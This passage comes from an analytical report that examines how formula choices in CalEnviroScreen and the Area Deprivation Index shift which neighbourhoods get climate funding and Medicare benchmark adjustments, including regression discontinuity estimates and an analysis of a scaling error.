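If ordinary choices can move this many tracts, someone inside the agency could in principle pick the choices that suit them. To see how far this could go, Huynh and colleagues searched for the formula that would most help or hurt a chosen group. In simplified form, the problem is:

maximise Φ(f(W, p, a)) over W, p and a

Here f is the CES formula, W is the set of indicator weights, p is the scaling method and a is the method of combination. Φ counts the designated tracts that belong to the chosen group. For political parties, the auditors assigned each tract to the party of its State Assembly member. They kept every weight between 0.1 and 0.9, so no indicator could count more than nine times as much as another. A search procedure then repeatedly adjusted the weights and kept the changes that helped.

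The search raised the number of designated tracts for the party with fewer of them by up to 39 percent, or lowered it by up to 34 percent. These are percentages of that party's designated tracts, not of all designated tracts. If the party had 300, a 39 percent increase would add 117. Huynh and colleagues describe these as the maximum possible changes, but this kind of search can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a larger shift may be possible.

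Nothing in the audit suggests that anyone at OEHHA has done this. Extreme weights would also be hard to hide, since the agency publishes its formula and would have to explain at a public workshop why linguistic isolation, say, counted nine times as much as poverty. It is more plausible that an official could choose between percentiles and z-scores based on a private preference for one of the resulting maps, then defend the choice in public because both methods are respectable. This doesn't require bad intent. As Benjamin Huynh told the reporters whose article LAist republished, developers who make these choices "are implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't".

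### Does leaving out race hide a burden?

Huynh and colleagues used only indicators that exclude race. In *Retooling CalEnviroScreen*, Liévanos (2018) asked whether the index loses something by leaving race out. The first version of CalEnviroScreen, released in 2013, included the share of non-white and Latino residents as a socioeconomic indicator. OEHHA removed it in version 1.1 so that agencies barred from considering race could use the tool. Environmental justice advocates objected that race affects where pollution ends up in ways that poverty can't explain.

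To test that claim, Liévanos tried to predict the pollution half of CES 2.0 from the characteristics of each tract. He first removed traffic from the official pollution score, because traffic is a source of pollution and he wanted to use it as a predictor. Removing it hardly changed the ranking, and the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.97 with the original.

He then fitted a spatial regression to 7,610 tracts. The predictors were racial composition, economic disadvantage, linguistic isolation, traffic, the share of land zoned for industry, and whether the tract lay in the smoggy air basins around Los Angeles or in the San Joaquin Valley. The model also allowed for similarities between neighbouring tracts that the predictors did not capture.

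Economic disadvantage predicted pollution until race was added to the model, when the Latino share of the population became the only social characteristic with a statistically significant effect. The effect was small. Each additional percentage point of Latino residents was associated with a pollution score 0.06 percentiles higher, so a tract that is 80 percent Latino would score about 3 percentiles higher than an otherwise similar tract that is 30 percent Latino. An additional percentage point of industrial zoning was associated with an increase of 0.28 percentiles, almost five times as much.

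Liévanos also combined race with other disadvantages, because they overlap in practice. He used principal component analysis, which condenses correlated variables into one measure. His measure of Latino cumulative disadvantage combines the Latino share of a tract with poverty, unemployment, low education, limited English and poor health. A one-point increase in this measure was associated with a 1.3-percentile increase in pollution. The equivalent measure for Black residents had no significant effect once the model included the other factors.

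Tracts with more Black residents did have more pollution before Liévanos added the other factors, so this result does not mean that Black neighbourhoods in California have clean air. Researchers often attribute such patterns to housing discrimination that confined Black and Latino families to areas near factories and highways. If they are right, traffic and industrial zoning are part of how segregation exposes people to pollution, and holding them constant removes some of the effect Liévanos was looking for.

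Liévanos shows that in CES 2.0, poverty and language did not account for all of the relationship between ethnicity and pollution. This finding does not by itself make the case for putting race back into the formula, because CES measures pollution directly and a heavily polluted Latino neighbourhood already gets a high pollution score, whatever the reason for the pollution. To show that excluding race costs such neighbourhoods money, a researcher would have to add it to the formula, recalculate the designations and see which neighbourhoods' designations changed, as Huynh and colleagues did with health indicators.

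The basic racial pattern seems to hold under at least one change of formula. Liévanos describes a study of version 1.1 by Cushing and colleagues, which found that Latino Californians, followed by Black Californians, were the most likely to live in the highest-scoring zip codes, whether the formula added or multiplied its components. So a change of formula can alter individual tracts' scores without much changing which groups live in high-scoring areas.

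### The state's case for one statewide score

In OEHHA's first response to the journal article, spokesperson Amy Gilson said the agency was reviewing the recommendations and that any change would need scientific evaluation and a public process, Piedmont Exedra reported. She added that CES's methods "are transparent to allow for these types of outside evaluations", a claim the audit supports.

OEHHA defended its approach more fully in 2026, in *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft*. The agency argues that a statewide tool has to work in very different regions and that one general method makes it broadly applicable, transparent and fair in allocating resources. It accepts that this method loses local detail. Some commenters had asked for different weights or a different structure. OEHHA replied that changes this large were not feasible for version 5.0, because the present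 model had taken years of consultation to develop and major revisions would need more research. It plans to revisit weighting when it considers climate data for version 6.0.

Transparency sometimes limits which data the agency can use. For diabetes, OEHHA considered the California Health Interview Survey but rejected it because its raw values cannot be published, which would have made the results harder to replicate. It instead chose PLACES, a federal dataset that models disease rates in small areas from survey responses.

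Cancer was harder to measure because privacy rules and small case numbers make local data unreliable. Community groups working with OEHHA named it as one of their main health concerns, but the agency and its partners reviewed the PLACES cancer figures and decided they did not fully reflect the risks disadvantaged communities face.

This weakens the part of the audit that adds health indicators. Huynh and colleagues took those indicators, including cancer, from PLACES and treated the resulting formulas as plausible alternatives. If OEHHA is right about the cancer data, some of the movement comes from adding a poor measurement. But the objection does not apply to the versions that change only how indicators are scaled and combined, and one of those moves 8.4 percent of tracts.

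The state's reasons for multiplying are less convincing. August and colleagues point out that regulators already multiply when they set exposure limits, because some people, such as children, may be ten times more sensitive to a chemical than others. But those multipliers apply to doses, whereas CES multiplies averages of percentile ranks, which do not show how many times worse off one tract is than another. Multiplication depends on such ratios because it treats doubling the pollution score as equivalent to doubling the population score.

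They also argue that multiplying distinguishes better between tracts because it spreads the scores over a wider range. But designation depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every CES score would widen the range further and designate exactly the same tracts.

In a 2025 paper that LAist quotes, August and other state scientists wrote that their methods favour general use "without sacrificing accuracy". Researchers can check the accuracy of a single indicator, for example by comparing estimated air pollution with monitor readings, but they have no such benchmark for the combined score. Huynh told Piedmont Exedra that ten experts asked to design such an index would probably produce ten very different algorithms. He repeated the criticism about version 5.0, describing a composite score to CalMatters (2026) as "a way of mashing a bunch of different numbers together".

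The practical argument for a single score is stronger than the technical one. A state with a reserved fund needs an eligibility rule, and residents can inspect and challenge a published formula more easily than officials' private judgement. Huynh and colleagues do not dispute this, and they praise the agency's openness. They propose combining several models rather than abandoning the index.

### Is instability a harm?

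The audit's finding that CalEnviroScreen is highly sensitive is separate from its finding that the tool could cause allocative harm. A tract's status can depend on choices that could reasonably have been made differently, even if no identifiable group gets less than it should.

One argument for treating instability as a harm in itself is that public bodies owe people a reason for their decisions. If a neighbourhood loses funding only because the state used percentiles instead of z-scores, officials can explain the calculation but may be unable to say why the neighbourhood deserved less. The argument has some force, especially when designation roughly doubles the money a tract receives. But a lottery also denies funding for reasons unrelated to need, and people often accept lotteries as a fair way to ration something scarce, partly because everyone with the same claim has the same chance.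 CES does not give tracts that equal chance, because its formula stays fixed between versions and the tracts it disfavours can lose out for years.

A neighbourhood's complaint is also stronger if more of the alternative versions would include it. The official formula looks like the outlier when an undesignated tract qualifies under all seven alternatives, but if the tract qualifies under only one, that alternative looks like the outlier. The 16.1 percent total counts both kinds of tract equally. Breaking it down by how many alternatives include each tract would separate neighbourhoods with a strong complaint from those that are simply close to the cutoff.

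The findings about groups come closer to showing harm, some more than others. Adding cancer and kidney disease to the index moves funding from Black neighbourhoods to others, but the audit cannot show which group the present index underfunds without a judgement about how much each illness should count. The same problem applies to the trade-off between poor people of colour and people of colour overall, unless we accept poverty as the standard of need.

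The evidence on foreign-born residents comes closest to showing harm, because it can be judged against the index's own aim. CES is meant to measure sensitivity to pollution, and emergency visits are a doubtful measure of it for people who avoid emergency rooms. A researcher would need data on respiratory illness that do not depend on whether people seek care, such as lung-function tests on a sample of residents, to confirm the harm. They could then compare undercoverage for foreign-born and US-born people with similar illness under each version of the formula. The preprint compares the make-up of tracts that change status, which shows who would gain from a different formula but not how many people in need the present one misses.

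## Estimating how much money a designation brings

A neighbourhood that loses its designation loses only the money the designation would have brought in. Simply comparing designated and undesignated tracts can't show how much that is, because designated tracts are poorer and more polluted and might attract climate spending anyway. Huynh and colleagues therefore used regression discontinuity, which estimates the effect of a designation by comparing areas just above and just below the cutoff. They studied spending from California's climate fund between 2017 and 2021, using scores from CalEnviroScreen (CES) 3.0.

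### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

A tract at the 75.5th percentile is designated and one at the 74.5th is not, though the two may be otherwise nearly identical. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) explains that *regression discontinuity* requires units just either side of the threshold to be alike in every way except the treatment. This assumption is plausible here because residents can't adjust their tract's score, and small changes to the formula reorder the tracts near the cutoff, so the side a tract lands on is partly arbitrary.

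Huynh and colleagues first added up each tract's funding and took the logarithm, so that the model would measure proportional differences and a few huge projects would not dominate. They then kept only the tracts close to the cutoff. A standard procedure for choosing the distance gave 3.86 percentile points, which leaves roughly 300 tracts on each side. Within that band they used local linear regression, which fits straight lines to the data near the cutoff. The lines matter because funding may rise with the score anyway, and a plain difference in averages would count that trend as an effect of designation. The model is:

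log(funding) = α + τD + f(X) + γZ + error

D is 1 for a designated tract and 0 otherwise, X is the tract's CES percentile, and f is the fitted trend. Z stands for other characteristics, including race and poverty. τ is the jump at the cutoff.

Designation increased funding by an estimated 104 percent (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 145 percent). Huynh and colleagues estimated that this increase came to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 designated tracts, or about $1 million each. They also estimated that 400 tracts that would qualify under their alternative formula had missed out on $632 million.

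### Robustness checks

The auditors repeated the estimate with a wider band, with curves instead of straight lines, and without adjusting for other characteristics. They also used propensity score matching, which pairs each designated tract with an undesignated one that has similar pollution and population data, and a machine-learning version of regression discontinuity. The table gives the range of estimated increases in funding.

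| Method | All projects | Only projects tied to CES 3.0 | Without high-speed rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity (8 versions) | 93–117% | 117–168% | 88–122% |
| Machine-learning version (2 versions) | 114–116% | 152–160% | 109–115% |
| Matching (9 versions) | 83–93% | 116–127% | 79–87% |

The last column leaves out high-speed rail because that money is recorded under the tracts where the state builds the line, although the line serves far more people than live in those tracts.

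None of the 57 confidence intervals includes zero, so designation very likely brings in more money. Adjusting for race, poverty and the two halves of the CES score barely changes the estimate in the main version (103.5 percent with the adjustment, 103.8 without), as we would expect if tracts on either side of the cutoff are alike.

*Incentivizing the Green Vote* (Vaze, 2025), a student thesis that uses the same funding data, reports that a project first funded under version 2.0 keeps following that version in later rounds. Some of the money spent after 2017 therefore followed an older map, which would shrink the measured jump at the newer cutoff. This probably explains the higher figures in the middle column. If so, the main method's result for projects tied to version 3.0, 133 percent, may be a better estimate of designation's effect on the money it governs.

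All 57 estimates rely on the same spending records and the same log scale, so their agreement can't reveal a problem with either.

### Spending assigned by rule

Some projects in the state's records list a State Assembly district but no tract. Huynh and colleagues divided that money among the district's tracts. They assigned funds reserved for designated tracts and other priority groups to those tracts. The rest went to non-priority tracts until their total matched that of the priority tracts, and the researchers then split any remainder equally.

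Suppose a district has 20 designated tracts and 80 others with no priority status, and receives $10 million, of which $4 million is reserved for the designated tracts. If the money is divided equally at each step, each designated tract would get $220,000 and each other tract $70,000. This roughly threefold difference is calculated without observing where any of the money went. If the reserved $4 million all went to the ten highest-scoring tracts, a tract just above the cutoff would get $20,000, compared with $70,000 for a tract just below it.

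The rule could also understate the effect. Spreading the unreserved $6 million evenly over all 100 tracts would widen the gap to $260,000 for each designated tract against $60,000 for each of the others. A better test would leave out district-level money, but none of the three versions of the data does.

The records had other faults. Of 4,203 projects, 158 had totals smaller than the reserved amounts they were supposed to include, and one had a negative total. USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, similarly concluded in its evaluation of the state's climate investments that the project dataset needs improvement and that working out what each community has received takes advanced analysis.

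### From a log coefficient to $2.08 billion

A jump of τ in log funding multiplies funding by e^τ, so an increase of 104 percent corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.71. If the coefficient was instead 1.035 and the auditors read it directly as a percentage, the true increase would be 182 percent.

The confidence interval is a reason to check whether the coefficient was converted to a percentage correctly. It extends 41.6 points on either side of the estimate, but an interval that is symmetrical on the log scale becomes lopsided when converted to percentages, as in the matching results (for example, 92.8 percent with an interval of 68.3 to 120.8). Huynh and colleagues might have skipped the conversion, or they might have converted the coefficient correctly and then approximated its standard error in percentage terms. The second explanation seems more likely because the matching estimates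 are much closer to 104 than to 182, although they come from a different set of tracts. Another researcher could settle the question by running the public code.

The estimate of $2.08 billion in extra money also appears to conflict with a chart in the preprint's supplement. If designation increases funding by 104 percent, it accounts for about 51 percent of what designated tracts receive, so the estimate implies a total of about $4.1 billion. Both ends of the published dollar interval ($1.56 billion and $2.41 billion) imply the same total. The chart puts funding for designated tracts at $2.6 billion over the same years, which would make the extra money about $1.3 billion. The chart may count only reserved funds, which would explain the difference.

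Even if the total is right, converting the percentage effect to dollars requires a strong assumption. Regression discontinuity estimates the effect near the 75th percentile, but reaching the $2.08 billion figure means applying that percentage to every designated tract, including those at the 99th. The worst-off tracts might gain less from designation because they would have attracted money anyway, or more because agencies favour them among eligible tracts. Matching can't resolve this because its largest sample for all projects contained about 1,400 tracts, so at least 600 of the 2,007 designated tracts had no close counterpart.

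Many of the comparison tracts just below the cutoff could also draw on reserved money, because low-income areas within half a mile of a designated tract have their own reserved share. The jump in funding at the cutoff is therefore smaller than the difference between designated tracts and tracts with no reserved money.

Displacement has the opposite effect. The fund is limited, so money reserved for one tract is unavailable to another. Two similar tracts might each receive $1.5 million if California had no designations, but $2 million and $1 million if one of them is designated. A regression discontinuity estimate would put the increase at $1 million, or 100 percent, although the designated tract has gained only $500,000 from the policy and the other has lost the same amount. The 104 percent is therefore a reasonable guide to what one tract near the cutoff stands to gain or lose from a change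 in its own status, but a poor guide to how much money the whole system of designations moves.

Huynh and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because private funders also use CES and don't publish detailed data. The estimate is also becoming dated, because both the funding rules and the designation have changed. According to California Climate Investments' *Investment Targets Established by SB 535*, projects funded before August 2017 followed an older rule that required only 10 percent of the money to go to projects inside designated communities. CalEPA's 2026 designation uses CES version 5.0 and covers a larger share of tracts, which must split the reserved money.

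### Who benefits from the money

Fahnestock (2024) found that California's climate funds were going to the most disadvantaged communities, and largely to places with a higher share of people of colour. But a project's location doesn't show who it helps. Vaze lists rebates for cleaner cars among the funded projects. A well-off household in a designated tract might claim one while its poorer neighbours have no use for it.

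OEHHA has directly estimated one benefit of the programme, the early deaths avoided by reducing fine-particle pollution. Hispanic residents made up 39 percent of the population but received 23.4 percent of this benefit, while white residents made up 37 percent and received 53 percent. OEHHA says age may explain some of the difference. Air pollution mostly kills older people, and California's white population is older, so equal improvements in air quality would still prevent more deaths among white residents. These figures show how far a group's share of a benefit can differ from what a map of spending suggests, but they don't show that the spending was unfair.

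Evidence from the federal Promise Zones programme raises a further difficulty, which is that an area's residents can change. This Obama-era designation for poor areas came with preference in some federal grant competitions, a federal liaison officer and five full-time volunteers. *Place-Based Policies for Neighborhood Improvement* (Bryant, 2025) compared winning urban neighbourhoods with those of finalists that lost. In the winning areas, poverty fell by 2 percentage points relative to the others and median household income rose by 8.1 percent.

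Part of this improvement probably came from new arrivals. The share of households earning over $100,000 rose by 1.9 percentage points from 6.5 percent, an increase Bryant considers too large to have come from existing residents. The share of non-white residents did not measurably change. The overall results lose statistical significance if the two groups were already following slightly different trends before the programme began.

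**Opportunity Zones.** This federal tax programme is closer to California's because eligibility depends on cutoffs, here for a tract's poverty rate and median family income. Governors then chose up to a quarter of the eligible tracts in their state, so crossing the cutoff made designation possible but not certain. *rd2d* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, treats this as a "fuzzy" design, in which the researcher divides the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of designation. If jobs rise by 1 percent at the cutoff and the chance of designation rises by 25 percentage points, the estimated effect of designation is a 4 percent rise in jobs.

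According to Bryant's summary of the research, Opportunity Zones had mixed effects on employment and no effect on earnings or poverty. The zones give tax relief to private investors, so these results cannot be compared with California's 104 percent. The results do show that a tract can hold a valuable designation for years without its residents earning more.

### Winning and spending grants

Unlike California's reserved share, the 40 percent goal of the federal Justice40 programme was not binding. *Equity and Efficiency in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law's Adaptation Investments* (Rudik, Lemoine and Marcheva, 2025) traced $10.1 billion of climate adaptation money covered by the goal. Designated tracts received 30 percent of it, slightly less than their 32.7 percent share of the population. Like the California audit, this study had to estimate where much of the money went, often by drawing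 a 10-kilometre circle around a project. *Follow the Money* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2024) found that the first two years of federal infrastructure awards in California might also miss the goal.

A common explanation for such shortfalls is a lack of administrative capacity, meaning the staff, money and expertise to apply for a grant and carry out the project. Resources for the Future's *Implementation of Justice40* argues that many underserved communities can't manage an arduous application, which leaves agencies with few suitable applicants. Kristin Smith's study of a federal disaster-resilience programme found that less than a fifth of the grants went to communities with low capacity, according to The Rural Blog (2023). Some low-capacity communities could not afford the share of project costs that applicants had to pay. The agencies that pass the money on can be short of staff too.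 State grant workers told researchers that they lacked the time to talk to communities, according to Route Fifty's *State workers fear federal grants won’t reach many disadvantaged communities* (2023).

Rudik and colleagues found that, among designated tracts, competitive grants favoured those with higher poverty, while money controlled by states favoured those with lower poverty. If capacity were the whole explanation, competitive grants should have reached poor places worst. One possible reason they did not is that the applicant is often a city or state agency, so a poor tract in a well-staffed city can still get money. Federal agencies had also introduced rolling deadlines and paid for technical help. The finding is a correlation and covers only $1.32 billion of competitive grants.

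Bryant's results also weakly suggest that local effort matters. Promise Zones that still had an active website or social media presence in their ninth year improved about twice as much as the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. In California, the 104 percent figure is an average, so it could mask differences due to local capacity. Designation might triple funding in tracts with an experienced city government but do nothing in unincorporated settlements, which environmental justice groups told the USC Dornsife evaluators were still being left behind. Estimating the jump separately for the two kinds of place would test this.

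Help with applications doesn't increase the money available. The EPA received about 2,700 applications for its Community Change Grants, requesting more than $40 billion, so even well-prepared applicants were unlikely to win. Winners can also lose their grants before spending them. By December 2025, all 105 awards in a $1.6 billion federal programme for mostly lower-income communities had been cancelled, according to E&E News' *How EPA Grant cancellations Are Affecting Three Low-Income Communities* (2025). A federal judge had ruled in June that ending some of the EPA's environmental justice grants was unlawful, according to EDGI's *The Cost of Cuts to EPAs Environmental Justice Grants* (2025). Other lawsuits were continuing.

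## Recalculating the Area Deprivation Index used in Medicare payments

From 2023, Medicare used the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) to change what it paid groups of healthcare providers according to where their patients lived. This is more automatic than a grant, which reaches only places that apply for it. The ADI, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin publish on the Neighborhood Atlas website, ranks block groups across the country from 1 (least deprived) to 100 (most deprived). It has 17 indicators, but because of a fault in how the researchers combined them, home values and incomes decide almost the whole ranking.

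### How a patient's address changes a payment

Accountable care organisations (ACOs) are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that take responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of Medicare patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets each ACO a target for total spending on those patients, called a benchmark. An ACO that spends less than its benchmark keeps some or all of the savings, and one that spends more may have to repay some or all of the excess.

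CMS bases benchmarks largely on past spending. People who have long gone without care have low past spending, which lowers the benchmark, so an ACO that starts treating them properly may exceed it. CMS's *PY2025 Financial Operating Guide* gives this as the reason for adjusting benchmarks in ACO REACH (Realizing Equity, Access, and Community Health), a trial payment model that began in its present form in January 2023.

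In the first year, CMS scored each patient on the ADI rank of their block group and on whether they also had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Biden administration first attempt to use social risk*, an analysis by the consultancy HSG, describes the method. Each patient in the top tenth of scores raised the ACO's benchmark by $30 a month. Each patient in the bottom half lowered it by $6, according to *Health Equity Adjustment Under ACO REACH Program* (2024), a paper from the actuarial firm Wakely.

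These amounts cancel out across all patients in the model, because adding $30 for a tenth of patients raises the average by $3 per patient, and subtracting $6 for half of all patients lowers it by $3. The 2023 adjustment therefore moved money between ACOs without adding any. If the index ranked a poor neighbourhood as less deprived than it was, the local ACO could lose money as well as miss out on a bonus.

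CMS changed the scale in 2024. Its *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2024 (PY2024) Model Update* sets increases of $30, $20 and $10 a month for patients in the top three tenths of scores, no change for the next four tenths, and a $10 reduction for the bottom three. The adjustment now adds an average of $3 per patient per month, which is small beside the total cost of care. In a worked example in the 2025 guide, CMS adds $98,467, or about $2.97 per patient per month, to a benchmark of $39.4 million, an increase of 0.25 percent. The difference between individual patients can be larger, up to $40 a month, or $480 a year.

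The ACO receives this money, not the patient, and the amount depends on its contract. If an ACO already spends less than its benchmark, a $30 increase in the benchmark normally earns it the full $30 under the model's full-risk option and at most $15 under the option that splits savings equally with Medicare.

The Shared Savings Program, Medicare's main ACO programme, makes advance payments to some ACOs to help them invest in care. It pays more when more of their patients have Medicaid, receive a low-income subsidy for prescription drugs, or live in a block group at or above the 85th percentile of the ADI. In *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, Petterson (2023) tested which block groups would reach that threshold if the index were calculated differently.

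### A missing step in the formula

Gopal Singh developed the original ADI in a 2003 paper, using data from the 1990 census. He used principal component analysis, the method Liévanos used to combine race with other disadvantages, and obtained a weight for each of the 17 indicators. The weights are meant for standardised values, the z-scores that Huynh and colleagues tried in CalEnviroScreen:

Score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₇z₁₇

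The Wisconsin researchers multiplied Singh's weights by the raw value of each indicator. Some of those values are proportions between 0 and 1, such as the unemployment rate, while others are dollar amounts that can reach hundreds of thousands. CalEnviroScreen avoids this mismatch in scale by converting every indicator to a percentile before averaging.

To show the effect of the missing step, Petterson took each indicator's value at its 85th percentile of deprivation and calculated a score with and without that step. The table shows the four indicators measured in dollars and one measure of poverty.

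| Indicator | Weight | Raw value | Weight × raw value | Share of raw score | Share of standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | −0.0688 | $96,800 | −6,659.84 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| Median household income | −0.0977 | $36,854 | −3,600.64 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
| Median mortgage payment | −0.0770 | $985 | −75.84 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Median rent | −0.0781 | $692 | −54.05 | 0.5% | 6.2% |
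| People below 150% of the poverty line | 0.1037 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Other 12 indicators | | | | under 0.01% | 65.7% |

The dollar indicators have negative weights because higher values mean less deprivation. Home value and income together supply 98.8 percent of the raw score. The share of people below 150 percent of the poverty line has the largest weight of the 17 indicators but contributes almost nothing. If that share rose from zero to 100 percent in a block group, the raw score would rise by 0.1037, the same effect as a $1.51 fall in the median home value.

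The shares of the score that come from the two dominant indicators, home value and income, also vary by area. Where homes are cheapest relative to incomes, each accounts for about half of the score. In the tenth of block groups where homes are most expensive relative to incomes, home value accounts for 87.8 percent and income for 11.5 percent.

Home value affects a block group's rank even more than its 64.1 percent share of the score suggests. Nationally, published ADI ranks have a correlation of −0.98 with home-value ranks, so home values alone account for about 97 percent of the variation in the index. The correlation with income is −0.77, partly because richer places tend to have more expensive homes.

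Petterson confirmed the diagnosis by recalculating the index for 236,136 block groups from 2020 census survey data. Without standardisation, the results had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published ranks, and no block group was more than one percentile out. Petterson then recalculated the index using only two of its 17 indicators, home value and income. The results matched the published ranks nearly as well, and only one block group was off by as much as two percentiles.

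With the missing step restored, the correlation between the recalculated ranks and the published ones fell to 0.72. The standardised index correlates more strongly with income (−0.88) than with home values (−0.64). Updating Singh's three-decade-old weights made little difference. When Petterson derived new weights from 2020 data and standardised the indicators, the resulting index had a correlation of 0.99 with one that used the old weights.

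Home value is also a poor indicator because the census survey records it only for owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can set the median in a neighbourhood of renters. In the tenth of block groups with the lowest home ownership (under 23 percent of households), the average margin of error for the median home value was $105,418. These block groups had an average poverty rate of 21 percent, yet their home values averaged $349,701, compared with $290,545 nationally.

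### Poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities

The effect is clearest in Washington, DC. The published ADI put nearly the entire city in the least deprived 30% of the country. Azar and colleagues, whose 2023 article prompted much of the dispute, found that none of the city's block groups would meet the Shared Savings Program's threshold. Petterson calculates that 85 of the city's 532 block groups would qualify if the indicators were standardised.

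Robst, Cogburn and colleagues (2024), in *The development of the Community Deprivation Index*, compared the ADI with a corrected index of their own. In Washington, the poorest tenth of block groups by household income had an average rank of 35 on the ADI and 90 on the corrected index, while the richest tenth averaged about 2 on both. In New York City, the Bronx rose from 27 to 77 and Brooklyn from 9 to 50.

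Under the 2023 payment rules, a patient without Medicaid whose block group had a rank of 35 would probably have been in the bottom half of scores and lowered the ACO's benchmark by $6 a month. With a rank of 90, the same patient could have been in the top tenth and raised it by $30 a month. In some of the poorest parts of the capital, the difference for one such patient would be $432 a year.

About 16 percent of block groups nationally score at or above the 85th percentile on each version of the index, so correcting the scale mainly changes which places qualify, not how many. The table shows how the share of qualifying block groups changes in selected places.

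| Place | Published ADI | Standardised ADI |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Washington, DC | 0% | 16.0% |
| Virginia | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Ohio | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Kansas | 30% | 13.2% |

Kansas, where homes are cheap, ranked as the seventh most deprived state on the published index, behind Mississippi, Arkansas, West Virginia, Alabama, Kentucky and Oklahoma. It falls to 27th when the indicators are standardised. Standardising has the opposite effect in Connecticut, where 295 block groups qualify on the standardised index and only 36 of those also qualified on the published one.

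State totals can hide much of the change. Virginia has nearly the same share of qualifying block groups under both versions of the index, but fewer than half of those that qualify on the standardised index also qualify on the published one. Nationally, the overlap is 54 percent. More than 17,000 block groups that would pass the threshold on a correctly scaled index fail it on the published one.

The effect on racial groups is less clear. HSG's *CMS Announces ACO REACH Policy Changes for 2024* links the 2024 changes to concerns that the national ADI makes dense urban areas with large Black and Latino populations look low in need. Washington and the Bronx fit that description. But several of the states that benefit most from the published ADI, including Mississippi and Alabama, also have large Black populations, and their cheap homes help them qualify. Others, such as West Virginia and Kentucky,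 are mostly white. The mistake could have harmed Black patients in expensive cities while helping those in the rural South.

Neither Petterson nor Robst and colleagues break their results down by race. The closest evidence comes from Robst and colleagues, who found that a federal index of minority health vulnerability has a correlation across counties of 0.23 with the ADI and 0.49 with the corrected version. This suggests that the correction brings the ranking closer to where vulnerable minority communities live. But the minority health index includes poverty and housing as well as race, so a better measure of poverty would raise the correlation anyway. A direct measure of the harm would compare each racial group's undercoverage at the 85th percentile under the published and the standardised ranks.

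### The case for leaving the index alone

The argument was over whether the Wisconsin researchers' method of calculating the index mattered. They did not dispute that they had used it, and by Petterson's account they had confirmed this to Hannan and colleagues, who found that the ADI put deprived parts of New York City among the least deprived areas.

In a July 2023 reply that Petterson quotes, Powell, Sheehy and Kind defended the index by pointing to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles that had used it, many of which linked it to health outcomes. They dismissed their critics' articles as opinions that offered no well-validated alternative. Their argument deserves serious weight in choosing a payment formula, because an agency takes a risk when it swaps an index with years of published results for an untested one. A composite can also be useful for reasons its designers did not intend. Home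 values reflect wealth, which income misses and which matters to retired people.

Petterson answers that almost any sensible measure of deprivation correlates with health, because the indicators correlate with one another. Judged by its correlation with health, the poverty rate alone is at least as well validated as the ADI. In the exchange, Rehkopf and Phillips went further, recommending that researchers reinterpret every study that used the Neighborhood Atlas version as "capturing associations with median home values".

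The defenders' evidence is stronger than this reply suggests, but it does not answer the complaint about cities. Robst and colleagues found that across census tracts, life expectancy has a correlation of −0.65 with the ADI and −0.67 with their corrected index. By this test the faulty index performs almost as well as the corrected one. But low home values and hardship go together in most of the country, so the national correlation can be strong even if the index fails in the places where they do not. Azar and colleagues found only very weak relationships between the ADI and life expectancy within New York, Washington and San Francisco. Even a large number of studies of the whole country, or of mostly affordable areas, would not reveal that failure. High home values also do not make an area's poor tenants better off.

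In July 2023 the Wisconsin researchers released a revised index, version 4, which uses shrinkage, a technique for steadying figures that come from small samples. They wrote in their change log that this produced very little change in the rankings. But Petterson compared the two versions and found that 89.4 percent of block groups had a different percentile. About a tenth had risen by 10 points or more, and another tenth had fallen by as much. The revision also left the scaling fault in place. The new version still had a correlation of −0.94 with home values, and its correlation with the standardised index fell slightly, to 0.68.

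Petterson does not think standardisation would completely fix the index. It would still rely on imprecise figures for small areas and fill gaps with tract and county averages. Petterson also doubts that home value measures deprivation at all.

### The Community Deprivation Index

In a CMS-funded study, Robst and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, developed the Community Deprivation Index (CDI). It standardises every indicator, derives new weights from data for 2015 to 2019, and updates dated indicators. The share of households without high-speed internet replaces the share without a telephone, and the share of adults with a bachelor's degree replaces the share who finished high school. The measure of income inequality now compares households earning under $20,000 with those earning over $100,000, where the old cutoffs were $10,000 and $50,000. The researchers also tested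 ten additional indicators and kept one, the share of people without health insurance, which brings the total to 18.

The CDI uses shrinkage too. For each indicator, it replaces the block group's figure with a weighted average:

Adjusted value = k × block-group value + (1 − k) × tract value

The weight k is lower when the block group's own figure is less reliable and when block groups in the same tract resemble one another. Suppose a block group's median home value is $900,000, based on a handful of owners, and the whole tract's is $400,000. If k is 0.3, the adjusted value is $550,000. This reduces the influence of a few unusual houses, but also makes a poor block group in a richer tract look a little more like its neighbours.

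Robst and colleagues made these changes in stages, so their results show which had the largest effect. Standardisation, together with the updated indicators and weights, moved 70 percent of block groups into a different tenth of the ranking, including 198 that went from the least deprived tenth to the most deprived. Adding shrinkage then moved 23.5 percent of block groups into a different tenth.

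In 43 block groups, the rank was more than 90 points higher under the CDI than under the ADI. Median home values there exceeded $1 million, but owners occupied only 1.5 percent of the homes, compared with 64.8 percent nationally. Apart from home values and mortgage payments, every indicator pointed to severe deprivation.

The researchers also compared both indices with other measures of deprivation and health.

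| Measure (area compared) | Correlation with ADI | Correlation with CDI |
|---|---|---|
| Social Vulnerability Index (tract) | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Share of people with Medicaid (tract) | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Adults who report no exercise (tract) | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Adults with asthma (tract) | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life expectancy (tract) | −0.65 | −0.67 |
| Emergency visits by Medicare patients (county) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
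| Preventable hospital stays (county) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hospital readmissions (county) | 0.22 | 0.27 |

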